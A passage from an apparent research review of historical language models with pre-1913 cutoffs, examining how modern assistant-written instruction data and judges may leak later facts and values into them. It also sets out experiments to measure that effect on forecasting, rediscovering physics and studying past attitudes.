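| Czecho-Slovakia | Became a republic on November 27, 1918 | *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882 |
| Civil Rights Act | Abolished segregation in 1964 | *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that began in 1789 |
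| International Labour Organization | Founded at a conference in Washington in 1919 | None found |

Both series passed the 1913 filter because they were dated by their first issue, and both matches are plausible but imperfect. The volume on mineral resources dates the new republic to October 18, 1918, while the model gave November 27, so the model either altered the date or learned it elsewhere. The answer about the Civil Rights Act came from an earlier version of TypewriterLM, and the later version does not exactly reproduce it. The question had already stated that the Act abolished segregation, so the year in the answer is the clearest evidence of a leak.

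The answer about the International Labour Organization is the best candidate for a fact learned through tuning, because it came from the version tuned on History-SelfInstruct. Under the strict standard, that version was the only one to recall a later event, and it recalled just one, probably this one. But the responses in History-SelfInstruct come from the same kinds of old documents as the corpus. If a misdated periodical supplied the fact to both the corpus and the tuning data, the error came from the periodical's catalogue date, not from anything a modern assistant wrote.

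Testing the base model could help show whether a fact came from the instruction data. A researcher could give it the words "The International Labour Organization was founded in" and compare the probabilities it assigns to 1919 and to nearby years. If 1919 were clearly the most probable, the model would have learned the fact before tuning. If the base model gave the years similar probabilities and the tuned version strongly favored 1919, the instruction data would be the likelier source. Liu used a similar test on an early model with an intended cutoff of 1840. Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, and it ranked the first character of the next reign's name as the most likely continuation. After Liu rebuilt the corpus, that character dropped to 203rd.

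Searching the training data is better still, if the builders have released it. Statistical scores meant to detect whether a model trained on a particular document are a poor substitute. Arunkumar and colleagues tested two such scores on statements and minutes from the United States central bank. The scores separated documents by period and type instead of by whether the model had trained on them. For one model with a searchable corpus, they could count exact matches.

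### Why these tests don't measure values

None of these methods can show whether a model learned its opinions from a modern assistant. Nobody in 1913 could have known the answer to the question about an organization founded in 1919, but people before 1913 already disagreed about whether a wife should obey her husband, so neither answer to that question proves a leak. Surprise scores don't help much because the event descriptions are brief and mostly neutral. A model could have high surprise scores on every event after 1913 and still give Claude's advice about marriage. Luo and colleagues concede that History-EVENT may miss social values from after the cutoff.

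*Time Machine Experiments* tested talkie's moral views by turning old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is", which talkie completed with a judgment and a reason. It sampled 25 completions for each of 12 sentences. On ten of the 12, talkie's usual judgment was the opposite of GPT-5.5's. Any influence modern assistants had on talkie therefore did not give it a current assistant's opinions on most of these subjects.

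Talkie could still have moved somewhat from the views in its corpus. The researchers compared its usual answers to eight of the questions with the oldest available Gallup polls and found that the two agreed on five. Coin tosses would have a better than one-in-three chance of matching the polls on at least five. The polls also postdate talkie's cutoff, because Gallup began polling only in 1935.

The study does not compare talkie's moral views before and after tuning. It is also unclear which version gave the answers, because one passage describes the model in the experiment as instruction-tuned and another states that it "has no instruction tuning and cannot be instructed". If the answers came from the base model, they are not evidence about the effect of tuning.

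*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of models from seven modern families. It found that the base models already represented five kinds of moral concern separately in their internal states, and that tuning rearranged these representations. A historical base model probably also represents many moral distinctions, but its corpus may connect them with different conclusions than a modern corpus does.

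According to *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a tendency already present in the base model comes from pretraining, and one that appears only in the tuned model probably comes from tuning. But the format of the test can affect the result. The study measured whether models were more likely to break a moral rule when acting than when judging the same act. Addressing the base model as "you" made it more likely to break the rule, even with nothing to gain. The paper therefore does not treat its base-model figure as a validated comparison with the tuned model.

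### The missing experiment

The clearest test would be to tune copies of one historical base model on instruction sets that differ only in who wrote the answers. Readers would then classify the tuned models' replies to moral questions without knowing which model produced each reply, and researchers would compare the results with the base model's continuations. No published study appears to have done this with a historical language model.

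The closest experiment uses modern models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of teacher models to favour the survey answers of opposing groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Both teachers in a pair then answered the same 5,000 questions about mathematics, common sense or general knowledge, and the researchers tuned smaller base models on these answers. None of the questions asked for an opinion, but the smaller models still moved toward their teachers' views. This happened in all three model families and for all three kinds of question.

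This is close to the missing experiment because the questions stay the same and only the author of the answers changes. It also suggests that removing every moral question from an instruction set might not keep out the assistant's values. But the teachers had been deliberately trained to hold opposing views, so they probably differed more than an ordinary assistant and an old book do. The students had also learned about present-day American politics during pretraining, whereas a model trained on text up to 1913 would have no such knowledge to build on, apart from any later text that leaked into its training data.

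The same study found that tuning exaggerates any imbalance of opinions in its data. When more than half of the opinion examples favoured one group, the tuned models favoured that group by a larger margin on questions covered by the training data. Having the models reason before answering reduced the effect. If this holds for historical models, an instruction set in which 70% of answers about marriage have a modern framing could produce a model that answers that way almost every time.

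Other work on modern models leaves more doubt about the cause. Bhatia and colleagues found that the same base model took different stances after tuning on different datasets, but the datasets differed both in their questions and in who wrote the answers.

TypewriterLM would be a good starting point for the missing experiment, because its builders have released the base model and both instruction sets. History-LIMA already pairs about 1,000 old answers with questions. Researchers could keep those questions and create other versions of the answers, matched for length:

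| Instruction set | Who writes the answers | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Authors of the old texts | The effect of learning to answer at all |
| Grounded | A modern assistant, using only words from the old passage | Whether the assistant's choices matter when its vocabulary is restricted |
| Free | A modern assistant, imitating the period | The full effect of assistant-written answers |
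| Human | People today, imitating the period | Whether assistants differ from other modern authors |

For each moral question, let *s* be the share of a model's answers that take a given position. The effect of having an assistant write freely is

$$(s_{\text{free}} - s_{\text{base}}) - (s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{base}}) = s_{\text{free}} - s_{\text{original}}$$

Comparing the two tuned models gives the effect of the assistant's authorship without using the base model, whose continuations are the hardest to code. Suppose 70% of the base model's usable continuations recommend the cane for a disobedient child, compared with 60% of answers after tuning on the original set and 25% after tuning on the free set. Learning to answer would account for 10 percentage points of the change, and the assistant's authorship for another 35. The base model is still needed to find out which tuned model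 stayed closer to the corpus.

Many base-model continuations would take no position, and those that did might disproportionately reflect sermons or advice books. Unfinished sentences like those in *Time Machine Experiments* would reduce this problem, since both base and tuned models can complete them. The wording needs careful testing, however. Talkie completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy" as if it referred to childbirth until the researchers added "deliberately". Tuned models should also answer the same questions in an ordinary chat, because that is how people would use them and the format might change their answers.

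To test the judge's influence, researchers could repeat talkie's preference training with judges that have different moral views and see whether its advice changes. *Imprinting* (2026) trained two modern models using scores from teachers with different attitudes to harm. In all three training runs for each model, scores from a harm-avoiding teacher produced a more harm-avoiding student than scores from a harm-accepting one. Most of the difference came from the harm-accepting teacher. Scores from an unmodified teacher often had much the same effect as those from the harm-avoiding one.

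The work involved would be modest by the standards of this research. Four instruction sets with three training runs each would produce 12 tuned models, to be compared with one base model. If each model answered 40 questions ten times, there would be 5,200 answers to code. Having two readers spend a minute each on every answer would take about 173 hours in total. The repeated training runs matter because ten answers from one model show how consistent that model is, but not whether another run on the same data would have produced the same opinions.

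## Which uses of a historical model does this contamination spoil?

The harm done by modern instruction data depends on what a researcher wants from the model. A single later fact can ruin a forecast, while a chatbot's tone hardly affects it. Researchers testing whether a model can rediscover a scientific theory must check for hindsight in the questions and the scoring. In studies of past attitudes, tone and moral framing do the most damage because they are part of what the researcher is measuring.

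### Forecasting from past text

Economists often give a language model an old document and check whether it can predict what happened next. The check is misleading if the model's training text covers the outcome, a problem known as lookahead bias. For example, a model given a 2021 statement from the US central bank may predict rising inflation because it was trained on text about 2022, even if nothing in the statement suggested it.

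Arunkumar and colleagues measured this bias on 429 statements and minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. They used ChronoGPT as a control, giving each document to a version whose training ended the year before the document appeared. They also tested seven modern models with no such limit.

The first test measured memory alone, with questions about past economic growth that supplied only the date. Models that could not have learned most of the outcomes reached an AUC as high as 0.64, partly by guessing from the era, so chance (0.5) is the wrong baseline. A model trained up to 1913 would have the same advantage on the question of which of two countries was richer in 1930, since such rankings change slowly. The modern models scored 0.66 to 0.83, and six of the seven clearly beat the date-limited control.

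Arunkumar and colleagues then tested whether this memory improved forecasts. They added each model's reading of the documents to a statistical estimate of current growth that used only the data available at the time. The table gives some of the results. Error is root mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Source of the reading | Memory test (AUC) | Forecast error | Improvement over the control |
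|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, date-limited control | 0.48 | 1.962 | n/a |
| ChronoGPT, 2011 cutoff | 0.64 | 1.951 | 0.6% |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 cutoff | 0.64 | 1.895 | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, modern | 0.79 | 1.895 | 3.4% |
| Mistral-7B, modern | 0.83 | 1.914 | 2.4% |
| No document | n/a | 1.913 | n/a |

None of the improvements was statistically significant, but the test could reliably detect only improvements of about 9% to 13%, so this result doesn't show that the modern models are safe for forecasting. The statistical estimate was also a poor tool, since predicting the average of past growth gave an error of 1.890. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore advise against relying on forecast accuracy to detect lookahead bias.

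The way they read the documents also explains why modern manners matter so little here. The models wrote no prose. For a document *d*, the researchers asked, for example, whether policy was "more" or "less" restrictive than neutral, and compared the probabilities of the two words. They then subtracted the result for the same prompt with "N/A" in place of the document:

$$\tilde{\delta} = \log\frac{p(\text{more} \mid d)}{p(\text{less} \mid d)} - \log\frac{p(\text{more} \mid \text{N/A})}{p(\text{less} \mid \text{N/A})}$$

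If instruction tuning had made a model favour "less" by the same amount for every document, the bias would cancel out. A habit of hedging in full sentences would not appear.

Modern models wrote much of ChronoGPT's instruction data, but the data had passed a filter meant to remove later knowledge. The control's score of 0.48 does not suggest that the data taught it how the economy would grow, though a test of 100 quarters is too small to detect a slight leak of later knowledge.

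Forecasts of social change are an exception. Suppose someone asks a model with a 1913 cutoff whether British women will be able to vote in parliamentary elections by 1930. If a modern chatbot's answers have taught the model to take women's equality for granted, it may be more likely to answer yes. That answer would be correct, but it would come from the model's modern values.

### Rediscovering later science

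In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen describes a test proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The test is whether a model trained only on data up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A modern chatbot style would not spoil the result, because a model that worked out the theory and presented it as a bulleted list would still have made the discovery. A later physics textbook in the training data would spoil it, and so could a question that gives away too much.

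Hla tried a version of this experiment with GPT-1900. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model card for one version, Hla trained the base model further on physics texts and then on physics instruction data. Hla then applied reinforcement learning using observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. A modern model framed these contradictions, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers for correctness. The test prompts also listed the classical assumptions relevant to each problem.

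Each of these choices gives the model some hindsight. According to the model card, GPT-1900 must work out "why its 19th-century physics fails to explain the observations", but physicists in 1900 did not know which of their unsolved problems required new physics. Irregularities in the orbit of Uranus had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846, which explained them without any change to Newton's theory of gravity. Mercury's orbit was irregular too, so astronomers looked for another planet, but there was none, and general relativity later explained the orbit. Someone choosing test problems today knows to include Mercury and to present it as a failure of Newton's theory.

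Listing the assumptions in the prompt narrows the search further. For example, if a prompt about the photoelectric effect states that light delivers its energy continuously, the model can come close to Einstein's answer by denying that statement. The model still has to choose the right assumption and explain what follows from denying it, but finding the assumption that everyone had overlooked was a large part of the original discovery.

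The scoring matters most if it also provides the reward in training. Hla used a method called REINFORCE, which in its basic form changes the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to problem *x*. Answers become more probable in proportion to their rewards. A judge that uses modern physics to score answers can lead the model toward the accepted answer without stating it, much as calls of "warmer" and "colder" lead a child to a hidden object. If the model later does well on similar problems, it may have learned that answers about lumps of energy earn high rewards.

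According to the card, this version scored 0.58 on physics and a later one did better. The card gives no score from before reinforcement learning, so the card alone does not show how much that training helped. The released version comes from training step 385, where the score peaked, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate a model's ability. Hla's cautious conclusions from the experiment are appropriate given how much help the model received.

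Adding false leads to the test would make it more convincing. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new form of radiation, N-rays, which turned out not to exist. If a model revised its physics as readily for N-rays as for the photoelectric effect, it would probably have learned only that the expected response is to reject classical physics.

### Studying past attitudes

Göttlich and colleagues hope that models such as Ranke-4B will extend measures of attitudes and beliefs back in time. They say these models reproduce the "normative judgments" of a period more reliably. Göttlich told forum readers that, during training, the team checks that the model learns facts from before the cutoff and not later ones. A model could pass this check, which covers only facts, and still give a modern assistant's opinions.

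The team has published sample answers from Ranke-4B, including some on women's employment and on hiring. Readers cannot safely judge from the harshness of an answer whether the model is authentic or modern tuning has softened it. Modern models asked to write as people of the past tend to exaggerate the attitudes that differ most from ours, so a harsh answer may be a caricature. A mild answer may be genuine, since some people before 1913 supported equal pay and wider employment for women.

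A single answer is weak evidence that a model is faithful to its corpus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faithful model would oppose married women's employment in 60% of its answers, a softened model in 30% and a caricature in 90%. One opposing answer doubles the odds that the model is faithful rather than softened, but lowers the odds that it is faithful rather than a caricature by a third. A hundred answers would easily distinguish the three models, but only if the researcher already knew that the faithful rate was 60%.

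That figure is hard to find. *Time Machine Experiments* used a 1936 Gallup question about whether a married woman should earn money if her husband could support her. The poll is of limited use for a model with a 1913 cutoff because it was taken 23 years later, during the Depression, when many people resented wives for holding scarce jobs. For 1913, researchers would have to compare the model's answers with surviving texts, which represent some groups far better than others.

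The right answer also depends on who is supposed to be speaking. Underwood and colleagues point out that people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people do in 2026. One of their benchmark questions asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. An Indian nationalist historian wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced it themselves, while a colonial government report of 1882 credited Macaulay's advocacy. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the right questions but the wrong descriptions of the author and date, its score for writing new passages and dialogue fell from 68.0 to 54.3. If a question to Ranke-4B doesn't specify a speaker, the answer may be right for a factory owner but wrong for a factory worker.

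Breen asked 70 copies of talkie their age, profession and where they lived. They were overwhelmingly male, a surprising number lived in London, and their professions included physician, journalist and gentleman. These answers mostly reflect who was published, but also which old texts were chosen for tuning. Breen suggests that the same base model tuned on Old Bailey trial records instead of etiquette manuals would have a totally different voice and different assumptions. If so, even with every modern word removed from the instruction data, the model's opinions would not be a neutral sample of the opinions in its corpus.

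Errors of this kind can also mislead people who never read the sources. *Time Machine Experiments* had 240 people in Britain and the United States predict and discuss the moral judgments of either talkie or GPT-5.5. Beforehand, both groups tended to think that people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. Participants' average rating of people a century ago then fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale in the talkie group, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

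Talkie's judgments evidently changed how people saw the past, but the experiment could not show whether the new view was more accurate. If tuning had made talkie's judgments harsher than those in its corpus, participants would have formed too low an opinion of 1930. The researchers also chose which of talkie's completions to show, partly based on whether people could understand them in present-day words and guess them. They gave priority to the most common position among the completions, which limits how much this selection could have misrepresented the model.

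### How much contamination is acceptable?

The main argument for tolerating some contamination is that people want to ask historical models questions, and the models answer badly without help. Underwood and colleagues accept that such models must lose some purity to hold a conversation. They also suggest that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on the difference between past and present, rather than from models kept ignorant of the present. Their evidence is that reasoning models, shown one of their own poor answers beside an authentic one, picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time.

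That ability would help a teacher who wants a convincing character for a class, but not someone who needs a forecast free of later knowledge or an estimate of how common an opinion was. Underwood and colleagues similarly distinguish a chatbot, which has to produce only one suitable answer, from a model for research, whose probabilities need to reflect how people of the period wrote.

Builders can serve both groups by also releasing the base model, as in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection. *Time Machine Experiments* used talkie's base model to score how probable participants' predictions were. Participants who had interacted with talkie wrote predictions that the base model scored as more probable. Claude's influence on the conversational version could not affect the scoring, but it could have affected what participants had learned to write.

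The strictest builders reject this compromise. Luo and colleagues restricted all of TypewriterLM's training responses to vocabulary from historical documents. Göttlich and colleagues intend their model for scientific use, so they want to protect the judgments it acquired in pretraining, though GPT-5 reportedly played some part in their tuning. *Time Machine Experiments* requires the cutoff to hold "in the system as deployed, and not only in the base model". It asks researchers to list every component of the system, say whether each contains later information, and separate the components that write text from those that only filter it.

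Levine and colleagues give another reason for strictness about modern data, although they used some themselves. They note that today's models are all related because they learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models wrote. A model trained on different sources could show which of their behaviors come from language in general and which come from the web. Tuning talkie with Claude's judgments and conversations partly relates it to these models, so only the base model is well suited to this comparison.

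Some critics think even an uncontaminated model would be poor historical evidence. In a forum discussion of the model built by Göttlich and colleagues, one reader suggested that its generic viewpoint was evidence of "nothing". Another called the project "a seance masquerading as science". A defender replied that no other source condenses the social norms of a period on this scale "untainted by the views of subsequent interpreters". That defence is reasonable for a base model trained on a clean corpus, but much weaker for a chatbot that learned to answer from Claude or GPT, because those models' answers reflect later views.
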